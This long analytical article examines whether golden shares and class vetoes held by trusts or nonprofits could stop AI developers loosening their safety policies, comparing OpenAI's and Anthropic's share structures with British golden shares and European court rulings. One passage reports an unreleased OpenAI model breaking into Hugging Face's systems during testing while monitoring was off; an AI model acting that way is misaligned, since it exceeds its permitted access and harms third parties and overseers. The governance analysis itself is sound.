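# Golden shares and class-vote vetoes over corporate policy changes, and whether they can protect an AI safety policy

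## What a class veto is and how a safety policy gets loosened

A golden share lets its holder block certain company decisions, even if the holder owns very little of the company and all the other owners disagree. Governments have kept golden shares in industries they privatised, and trusts hold them at some news organisations to guard editorial independence. Dutch foundations and venture capital investors use similar rights. A golden share is one kind of class veto, which is a right attached to one class of a company's shares to stop a listed action by withholding consent. Venture lawyers call the clause that lists the actions a protective provision.

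The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies, which state what dangers they test for and what safeguards they require before training or releasing a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar documents by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Developers write these policies themselves and can weaken them. Whether a trust or nonprofit with a class veto could stop them from doing so depends on fairly ordinary company law.

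### Shares, classes and the board

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that a majority of large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Anthropic did too, so Delaware's rules are a natural starting point. A corporation's owners hold shares, also called stock. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each share carries one vote unless the company's founding document provides otherwise, and the stockholders meet every year to elect directors. The directors form a board, which manages the company or directs the officers who do.

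A company may also divide its shares into classes with different rights. Under the Delaware Code, a class can have full, limited or no voting power, plus any "special rights" stated in the founding document. These rights need not be proportional to the money invested, so a share can pay no dividend and carry no vote in elections but still give its holder one specific power.

The Class S company is a hypothetical Delaware corporation that trains AI models. Founders, staff and investors own its 100 million common shares, which carry one vote each and elect all seven directors. A nonprofit owns the only Class S share. That share pays nothing and has no vote in director elections. Its only right is that the company may not loosen its safety policy without the nonprofit's written consent.

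### Where a safety policy ranks

A company's rules are ranked, and a lower-ranking rule cannot override a higher one. The highest-ranking rules are in the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state (called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles of association in Britain).

| Layer | What it typically settles | Who can change it in the Class S company |
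|---|---|---|
| Charter | Classes of shares and their rights; limits on the board | The board proposes and the common stockholders approve; the nonprofit must also approve if the change would harm Class S |
| Bylaws | Meetings, quorums, officers' duties | The stockholders, and the board too if the charter gives it that power |
| Board policies | Anything the board has resolved, often including the safety policy | A majority of the directors at a meeting |
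| Management practice | Test designs, procedures, day-to-day rulings | Officers and staff |

Changing the charter is slow because the Delaware Code requires two steps. The board must first adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and then a majority of all outstanding voting shares must approve it, which in the Class S company means at least 50,000,001 votes. If an amendment would worsen a class's special rights, that class also votes separately, even where the charter gives it no vote on amendments. An amendment deleting the nonprofit's veto would therefore need the nonprofit's approval, since its one share is the whole class.

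A board can change its own policy quickly and without a stockholder vote. The Delaware Code sets the default quorum at a majority of the directors, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a seven-member board, four directors can rewrite the safety policy if everyone attends, and three can if only four attend. The board can also delegate the subject to a committee, which may consist of one director.

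Many of the important decisions are made lower still. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the developer's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The rules are also spread across several documents. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, contains training-run guidelines that the company had not yet codified and expected to keep changing. A veto over changes to the Preparedness Framework would not cover either of these other documents.

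The directors' legal duties do not provide the missing protection. Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this status adds little, because it relies on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, all of which a board intent on profit can satisfy on paper.

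Anyone who wants to take the safety policy out of the board's sole control has to do it through the company's charter. The board's power to manage is a default that the charter may limit, and the Delaware Code lets a charter require the vote of a particular class of stock for "any corporate action". On its face, that phrase is broad enough to include a change of policy.

### Electing, advising and consenting

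Special shares can carry at least three kinds of power over a policy, and people often confuse them. Suppose all seven directors of the Class S company want to drop a test that the safety policy requires before release.

If the nonprofit had the right to elect directors instead of a veto, the outcome would depend on numbers and then on personalities. With three of the seven seats it could lose four to three. With four seats it could win, provided its four directors agreed with it, but they owe their duty to the company and its stockholders and may sincerely conclude that the test is a waste of time. The nonprofit could then remove them, normally without giving a reason, and elect others. That takes time, and a model released in the meantime stays released. (A Delaware charter can also give one director more votes than the rest, so even a single seat could in principle control the board.)

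The power to elect directors is still broader than a veto, because it reaches the choice of chief executive, the budget and every other decision the board makes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see this as the strength of the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, where special shares (Class N and Class T respectively) affect who sits on the board. They also recount its best-known failure, in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft promptly hired him, he was back at OpenAI within a week, and the directors who had voted against him ultimately left. A veto holder, who only has to withhold a signature, has much less to do than a board replacing a chief executive, though the same investors and staff could press the holder to sign.

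A right to notice or consultation is weaker than a veto. The directors tell the nonprofit what they plan, listen to the reply and vote as they like. Under Anthropic's first policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that holds the Class T shares. In April 2026 the Trust gained regular briefings, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). None of these additions stops the board from amending the policy, but they do give the Trust information. A veto is worth little without such information, because its holder cannot refuse a change it has not heard about.

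If the nonprofit has a right of consent, the test stays in the policy until the nonprofit signs off on removing it, even if all seven directors and the owners of all 100 million common shares want it removed. But the nonprofit can only block changes. It cannot add a test, dismiss a careless officer or order anyone to run the evaluations properly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein liken a few government-appointed directors on an AI company's board to a proposed golden share for bank regulators. The comparison obscures an important difference, because the other directors can outvote a government appointee but nobody can outvote the holder of a veto.

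Even a real consent right is only as secure as the document that contains it. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's current policy requires both the Trust and the board to approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on how much risk the model adds to what already exists. Because that requirement is in the policy, whoever can amend the policy can remove it.

### The forms loosening takes

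Loosening means any change, exception or reinterpretation that lets a developer do what its earlier policy forbade or made conditional. Developers face pressure to loosen their policies because safeguards are expensive. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% in extra computing. The monitoring rule tightened the policy, but a later management that was short of computing power, or behind a competitor, would have an obvious reason to want to remove it.

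The most visible way to loosen a safety policy is to rewrite its text. A developer can raise the capability level at which a safeguard becomes compulsory, narrow the safeguard, or delete a category of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion as a tracked risk because, the company argued, it did not fit the new criteria. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Other edits are harder to classify. Anthropic's log for May 2026 records a revised threshold for novel chemical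 and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a stricter or a looser threshold.

Exceptions can loosen a policy without changing its main rule. Management might excuse one model from one test, or a standing exception in the policy might grow over time. Williams and Freund trace an exception of the second kind in Anthropic's policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards in a far more ordinary event, when another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The change was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that the commitment to pause was firm.

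A company can loosen a safety policy without editing it by reinterpreting the text. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, when a model's capabilities reach the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt ends. This wording now matters in practice because OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) take the strongest view of the framework's language, as stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

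Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves similar room for judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare such thresholds reached, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

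Finally, a company may fail to apply the policy. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. After missing the deadline, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is sensible, and a good holder might well have consented. OpenAI's case was more serious. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on it because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. That may not have breached any written rule. But a safeguard that depends on a model's capability fails when someone misjudges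 that capability, and a right to refuse amendments would not have helped.

### Five questions for the designer

Anyone drafting the Class S share has to settle five things.

1. **Where is the right written?** If it is in the charter, the company cannot simply delete it without the nonprofit's approval. If it is only in the safety policy, three directors at a thinly attended meeting can remove it.
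2. **What triggers it?** A clause that covers only "amendments" would catch Anthropic's footnote and miss a generous reading of "Critical". A clause that covers every change would make the company ask permission to tighten its rules.
3. **How can the company bypass it?** The board might merge the company into another whose charter has no Class S share, or move the training of models into a subsidiary with a policy of its own.
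4. **Who holds it?** The nonprofit needs people who can judge a technical argument for loosening, and enough independence from the developer to refuse.
5. **What happens on breach?** If the directors loosen the policy without asking, somebody has to find out, have the right to sue and obtain a court order before the model is released. The court must also decide whether the looser policy ever took effect.

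## What the special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic can block

OpenAI and Anthropic each have special stock held by a body with a public mission. The rights attached to that stock, as listed in OpenAI's agreement with California and the opening summary of Anthropic's prospectus, do not include a veto over changes to the company's safety policy. Both holders can still obstruct a loosening of the policy in other ways. OpenAI's nonprofit can do so more directly, through a safety committee whose power comes from a contract.

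### The six matters under Class N

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business, including its management. OpenAI then turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the equity and holds the Class N stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the conversion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who had fought the original plan, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained before agreeing not to object.

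California's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). As long as the Foundation holds Class N, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend Article III of its charter, which states the mission;
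3. agree to or complete a sale of the company or of its material assets;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue other stock that votes on directors (with an exception for Class B stock, which it may authorise freely and issue in acquisitions);
6. change the charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is not on the list. If the board raised the capability level at which a safeguard becomes compulsory, the change would not fall under any of the six matters. The first matter comes closest, because if the governance guidelines set out minimum safeguards, the company would need the Foundation's approval to delete them. But if the guidelines only required the company to follow whatever safety policy is in force, the board would remain free to rewrite that policy.

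The second matter covers a rule for directors' decisions as well as the mission statement. The memorandum requires a charter provision under which directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. According to Not For Private Gain's statement, this provision is in Article III of the charter that OpenAI filed on 28 October 2025. The Foundation can therefore veto its removal.

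That provision is unusual, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. An OpenAI director who voted to drop an expensive test in order to raise revenue would violate it. A director who sincerely believed that the test was helping a less careful rival get ahead could still vote to drop it, because that reason concerns the mission. A court would have trouble telling which of these reasons was behind a director's vote. The campaigners welcomed the provision but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

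### The safety committee's contract

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the power that matters most for a safety policy. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives this committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's remit includes the processes and practices OpenAI uses to develop and deploy models. Rewriting the Preparedness Framework clearly falls within that remit, so the contract is probably the closest thing at either company to a veto over loosening a safety policy.

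The exact scope of the right is unclear because the memorandum only requires it to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The committee's authorities come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which the campaigners were still asking OpenAI to publish in November 2025. If the committee approved every revision of the framework before the restructuring, it should have kept that power, but if it only reviewed major releases, a change to a footnote like the one Anthropic amended in May 2025 might never reach it.

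The contract is also easier to change than a charter. The Foundation and OpenAI Group can amend it between themselves, and OpenAI only has to send material amendments to California's attorney general "promptly", which could mean after signing. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify a notice period.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can also require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power covers cases that a veto over amendments would not. For example, management might interpret the framework's "Critical" standard leniently and clear a model on that basis, without amending the policy. The committee could still stop the release, and it would not have to show that anyone broke the policy. It could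 also use this power against a one-off exception or a badly run test if it found out in time.

Halting releases has less effect on what happens inside the company. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased and still being tested. The committee also oversees model development, so it could presumably have demanded better monitoring of such tests, but only if it had known that the monitoring was missing.

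The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The memorandum lets the chair observe all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receive everything its board regularly receives, along with any other safety information that board gets. Zico Kolter was chair when the restructuring took effect. How much the chair learns this way depends on what management tells the board. The campaigners thought it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts of their own.

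### The same directors on both boards

In November 2025, every Foundation director except one also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Most of the people who could vote for a looser policy as company directors would therefore also govern the nonprofit that is supposed to check them. The memorandum required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, by late October 2026. It also requires directors with both roles to attend annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

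Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. It argues that if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would mean very little. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Campaigners feared that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

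Other stockholders also have some power over the company's board. The filed charter lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, it would take about nine-tenths of the other votes to pass. That fraction would fall if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would also appoint the replacements, and a director removed from OpenAI Group's board could stay on the Foundation's board and its safety committee.

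### What the attorney general can do

A duty to notify California's attorney general backs up the Foundation's vetoes. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost.

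The four listed matters do not include loosening the safety policy, so if the committee approved a weaker Preparedness Framework, the change could take effect without any notice under this clause. Even for those four, the attorney general gets time to object but cannot veto the transaction, and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

The attorneys general may matter more as supervisors of the committee. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to its charitable mission and to the public. The campaigners argue that if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could intervene to enforce those duties. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". An ordinary class veto has no equivalent supervisor. If the nonprofit that owns the hypothetical Class S share consented carelessly,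 the other stockholders would have no obvious reason to complain.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission and a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit used to have. But it also considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit running charitable programmes with the powers of a minority stockholder. Its signatories regarded the approval right over safety decisions as the most important gain.

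Whether that gain lasts may depend on OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum alone, because both sides must consent in writing. But it can ask for that consent, and a future attorney general may be more willing to give it.

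### Class T before the listing

Anthropic created its Class T stock at the close of its Series C funding round and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives to balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose at key moments. It also designed the Trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a favourable legal account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents Class T as a way to fine-tune the public benefit corporation and describes how the Trust gains its power to elect directors in phases.

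By the autumn of 2026 the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) analyzed the charter as Anthropic had amended it that September. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected one. The Trust's four seats were a majority, but one had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted against a looser safety policy that October and the other three had voted for it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie and passed it.

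The Trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. loops supposed that the notice was meant to let the Trust respond through its directors. It did not come with a veto, so to block a transfer the Trust had to persuade its directors to vote against it or replace them in time.

### Classes T, F and E after the listing

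Anthropic's Class A stock was trading by late November 2026. Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, reported in *SEC Form 4* (2026) selling 830,000 shares on 27 November at prices between about $90 and $92. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the structure that came with the listing. The company filed it on 26 October as a preliminary document that it could still amend.

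Under those terms the Trust elects and removes the "Class T directors", whose seats make up a majority of those authorised. Empty seats count towards that majority but carry no vote. Class T otherwise has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Anthropic had already reduced the Trust's thousand shares to one in September, without changing the Trust's power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share has no expiry date.

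Under the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by giving advice and choosing directors. The Trust also approves certain risk reports, but only under the safety policy, which the board can amend.

Delaware's rule on class votes gives the Trust a veto over charter amendments that would worsen Class T's own rights. That veto protects the Trust's board seats, but the board still controls the safety policy.

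If Anthropic's management proposed dropping a safety test and the Trust objected, the Trust's directors could defeat the proposal, provided that all the Trust's board seats were filled and its directors agreed with it. If they disagreed, the Trust could remove them and elect others, who could restore the test later. Anthropic's directors may lawfully decide that a safeguard costs too much, but OpenAI's may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety issues.

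Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, while OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its nonprofit. In October 2026, the members of Anthropic's committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL). The Trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops inferred by elimination that it had also appointed Liddell.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

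The board decides the safety policy, and Class F gives the founders no vote on it. Class F does let them decide most questions that come before the stockholders, such as whether to approve a charter amendment the board has proposed. Each founder also owns about 240 million shares of ordinary Class A stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's exhibits include irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

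Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and, according to the prospectus, carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. Rijo notes that employees lose the stock if they leave for a competitor. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. None of these descriptions mentions a vote on the safety policy.

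### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics of Class T have long argued that its power lasts only as long as the stockholders tolerate it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not explained, and argued that the company had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

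Later accounts of this override describe different documents at different dates, which is why they seem to contradict one another. An early version of the charter set voting thresholds for changing the Trust, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described as the one moderately important piece of news in it. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. loops found no such override in the charter of September 2026. That charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic filed it as an exhibit in October.

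Most recently, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Class F's voting power helps explain why the founders would now be indispensable. Outside investors could once assemble a large majority, but all Class A holders together now have 49.9% of the general vote. If a rule required 75% of that vote, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes to meet it. At 85%, they would need about 70%. Investors could not reach either threshold without the Class F votes. A separate employee vote would add a second condition, which nobody could meet by buying stock because Anthropic issues Class E only to its staff. That would fit Mowshowitz's reading, in which the founders cannot overrule the Trust on their own.

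This is a mixed result for a safety policy. A fund that wanted faster releases could no longer organise other investors to abolish the Trust. But the founders include the chief executive, the person most likely to ask for a looser policy, and the employees work for him and own stock whose price might fall if a release were delayed. The employees also see the safety work at first hand, and might refuse to back a change they thought reckless. A Trust that expected to lose such a vote might avoid the dispute.

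Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders have left and Class F is gone, though he considers it a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. Its trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. According to the Reuters report, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms after Class F is gone, which would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for someone who does not share its mission gaining control of Class T. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

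A paper that Fortune covered in June rated Anthropic's structure the better model of the two, but did not credit it with resolving the tension between profit and mission. OpenAI's structure is stronger in theory on the narrower question of who can stop a company from loosening its safety policy, because a body outside the company's board can block a particular release.

### The two structures compared

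| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the special stock? | The OpenAI Foundation (Class N) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) |
| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation appoints all of them; a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove some | The Trust elects a majority of the authorised seats; the founders' Class F share normally decides the rest |
| Can the holder refuse a rewrite of the safety policy? | Not under Class N, but probably yes through the safety committee's contract | Class T's summary lists no such right; the Trust would rely on its directors |
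| Can it stop a release that the policy allows? | Yes, the safety committee can order a halt | Only through its directors |
| What must directors weigh on safety issues? | The mission alone | Stockholders' finances, people affected and the public purpose |
| What is the main weakness? | Most Foundation directors also sat on the company's board in November 2025 | Founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
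| When does the special stock expire? | When the Foundation chooses to give it up | It has no expiry date |

Either company could turn its arrangement into a true class veto by amending its charter. At OpenAI, the amendment would add the Preparedness Framework to the six matters under Class N. The board, which the Foundation appoints, would have to propose the amendment, and the stockholders would have to approve it. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors could propose a similar right for Class T, and the founders, with their 50.1%, would decide whether it passed.

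## Government golden shares and the European Court's tests

When the British government sold state companies to private investors in the 1980s, it often kept one special "golden" share that gave ministers a class veto. In December 1989 the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, held six of these shares, in British Telecom, Cable and Wireless, British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce, British Steel and the car maker Jaguar (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 6 December 1989). Buyers bid for two companies with golden shares, Jaguar and the oil company Britoil, and ministers allowed both takeovers. The European Court of Justice later ruled against most of the golden shares that came before it, but it upheld Belgium's, for reasons that are useful to anyone drafting a veto.

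### How the British shares worked

Jaguar's charter (its articles of association) barred anyone from holding more than 15% of its shares. Changing that rule required a 75% stockholder vote and the trade secretary's written consent, so a bidder could not buy control until both had agreed. The government created the golden share in August 1984, when it privatised Jaguar, to protect the company from unwelcome bids in its "formative years", as a minister explained in Hansard for 19 May 1986. The share was due to lapse on 31 December 1990.

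Other special shares protected different articles, and some had no expiry date. Rolls-Royce's articles limited total foreign ownership to 29.5%. In 1990 the company wanted to amend an article to make it easier for foreign investors to buy in through depositary receipts, tradable certificates that represent shares. The government consented because the overall limit would stay in place, according to Hansard for 6 June 1990. Most requests to a competent holder are probably like this one, for sensible changes that leave the main protection in place.

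Britoil's golden share affected who could run the company, but not who could buy it. Nigel Lawson, the chancellor, explained in Hansard for 11 January 1988 that the share came into force once somebody bid for, or gained control of, more than half of Britoil's ordinary shares. The government could then call a general meeting and outvote all the other stockholders on any resolution. This let it decide who sat on the board, and Britoil's articles left the running of the business entirely to the directors, so a bidder could own nearly all of the company without controlling it.

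### Britoil and BP

BP, a much larger British oil company, bid £2.27 billion for Britoil in December 1987. The Treasury responded that it would use its share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *B.P. bid rejected*. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher (1988), repeated this in a letter on 11 January, but both she and Lawson limited the promise to "present circumstances".

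BP kept buying, and by 1 February it had secured nearly 54% of Britoil's shares. Lawson now told Parliament that the golden share existed to stop an "unacceptable" change of control, and that talks with BP would settle whether BP was acceptable. His own 1982 speeches had included that qualification. But another minister had promised that same year that the safeguards would protect Britoil's independence against any attempt to take voting control, and the opposition quoted that promise to Lawson (Hansard, 1 February 1988).

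Three weeks later Lawson announced a deal, described in Hansard for 23 February 1988. BP, which by then owned about 80% of Britoil, promised that the two companies would spend at least £300 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990. BP also promised to manage its British, Norwegian and Irish oil production from Glasgow, and that the takeover would not reduce the total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen. The government would have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. In return, the government would not use its share as long as BP kept these promises. If BP broke them, Lawson said, the government could still replace the entire board.

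The government therefore used the share to win concessions that BP would probably not have made otherwise, although Britoil lost its independence. In July 1990 the government decided that BP had kept its promises, and gave up the share. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, pointed to a 24.5% increase in the reserves of Britoil's producing fields and a net gain of about 500 jobs. He also cited 87 planned wells, though BP itself would operate only 39. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, replied that Parliament's energy committee had wanted the government to keep the share for the time being, and had doubted that BP was honouring the spirit of its promises on jobs. When another member asked what the government could do if drilling fell after 1990, Morrison answered that BP would be free to operate like any other oil company, according to Hansard for 20 July 1990.

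### Jaguar and Ford

The government got nothing in return for waiving its rights at Jaguar. By October 1989 General Motors and Ford were both building stakes in the company, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. On 31 October Ridley announced that he would consent to lifting the ownership limit if 75% of the stockholders voted for it. Within days Ford agreed to buy Jaguar for $2.38 billion, according to a press report reposted by Honest John, *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989).

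Bryan Gould, the opposition's trade spokesman, asked why Ridley had not used the share to extract promises from the bidders first. Ridley replied that the share would expire in fourteen months, so a buyer who disliked his conditions could wait (Hansard, 31 October 1989). He said extending it would have needed a 75% vote of the stockholders, and probably clearance from the European Commission and the stock exchange. The share had also never covered the location of factories, research or new models, and he thought it would be wrong to use it to influence them.

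The expiry date weakened Ridley's position, but a fourteen-month delay would have been a disadvantage for Ford or General Motors, so he probably had more to bargain with than he admitted. He did not want to bargain, because he thought that Jaguar needed a strong partner and that its board and stockholders should choose one.

### The European Court's cases

European law soon made it harder for governments to keep such shares. The EC Treaty, then the legal basis of the European single market, prohibited restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and buying shares counts as a movement of capital. The Court treats a golden share as a restriction if it could discourage investors from other member states, even if it applies equally to domestic investors. The government must then show that the share serves a legitimate public aim, such as public security, and goes no further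 than necessary. A general financial interest is not enough, as the article *Turn of the Tide* explains in its summary of the early rulings.

| Country and year | What the state could do | Its main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Approve large stakes in privatised companies; limit foreign ownership of some | Choosing strategic partners and modernising industry | Lost |
| France, 2002 | Approve stakes in the oil company Elf above a tenth, a fifth and a third; oppose the transfer of four subsidiaries | Oil supplies in a crisis | Lost |
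| Belgium, 2002 | Oppose transfers of pipelines and other strategic assets; annul board decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Energy supplies in a crisis | Won |
| Spain, 2003 | Approve major decisions and large changes of ownership at several privatised companies | Public security and essential services | Lost |
| United Kingdom, 2003 | Refuse consent to winding up the airport operator BAA or disposing of an airport; enforce a 15% ownership limit | The share was ordinary company law | Lost |
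| Netherlands, 2006 | Approve major decisions at KPN (telecoms) and TPG (post) | For TPG, guaranteeing a universal postal service | Lost |
| Germany, 2007 | Use special voting rules and board seats at Volkswagen | Protecting workers and small stockholders | Lost |
| Germany, 2013 | Keep one of those voting rules | The amended law complied with the 2007 ruling | Won |

Portugal's approval system failed in *Case C-367/98* (2002) because its aims were economic, so the Court did not need to examine how well Portugal had drafted it. Portugal's limits on foreign ownership also discriminated openly against investors from other member states. In the French and Belgian cases, decided the same day, the Court accepted that protecting energy supplies was a legitimate aim.

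### Why Belgium won and France lost

The French decree gave the minister almost complete discretion to stop an investor from passing one of the ownership limits. Its only guidance was a general reference to protecting the national interest. In *Commission v France* (2002), the Court objected that investors had no way of knowing when he would refuse. France also had the power to oppose decisions about the four subsidiaries after the fact. The Court regards this kind of power as less restrictive than prior approval, but it rejected France's because it also lacked precise criteria. The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2002) emphasised that the Court had rejected France's method and not its goal.

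Belgium held golden shares in the pipeline owner SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its strategic assets, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to object.

Board decisions followed a faster procedure. Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within another eight working days. So if the company had properly invited the representatives to the meeting, it would know within twelve working days whether the decision was final.

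The Court upheld this arrangement in *Commission v Belgium* (2002) for several reasons. The companies did not need permission in advance, and their decisions stood unless the minister acted by a strict deadline. He could intervene only over strategic assets and management decisions about them, and only when energy policy was threatened. He had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. The European Commission, which had brought the case, also failed to show that a less restrictive system would let Belgium react quickly enough in a crisis.

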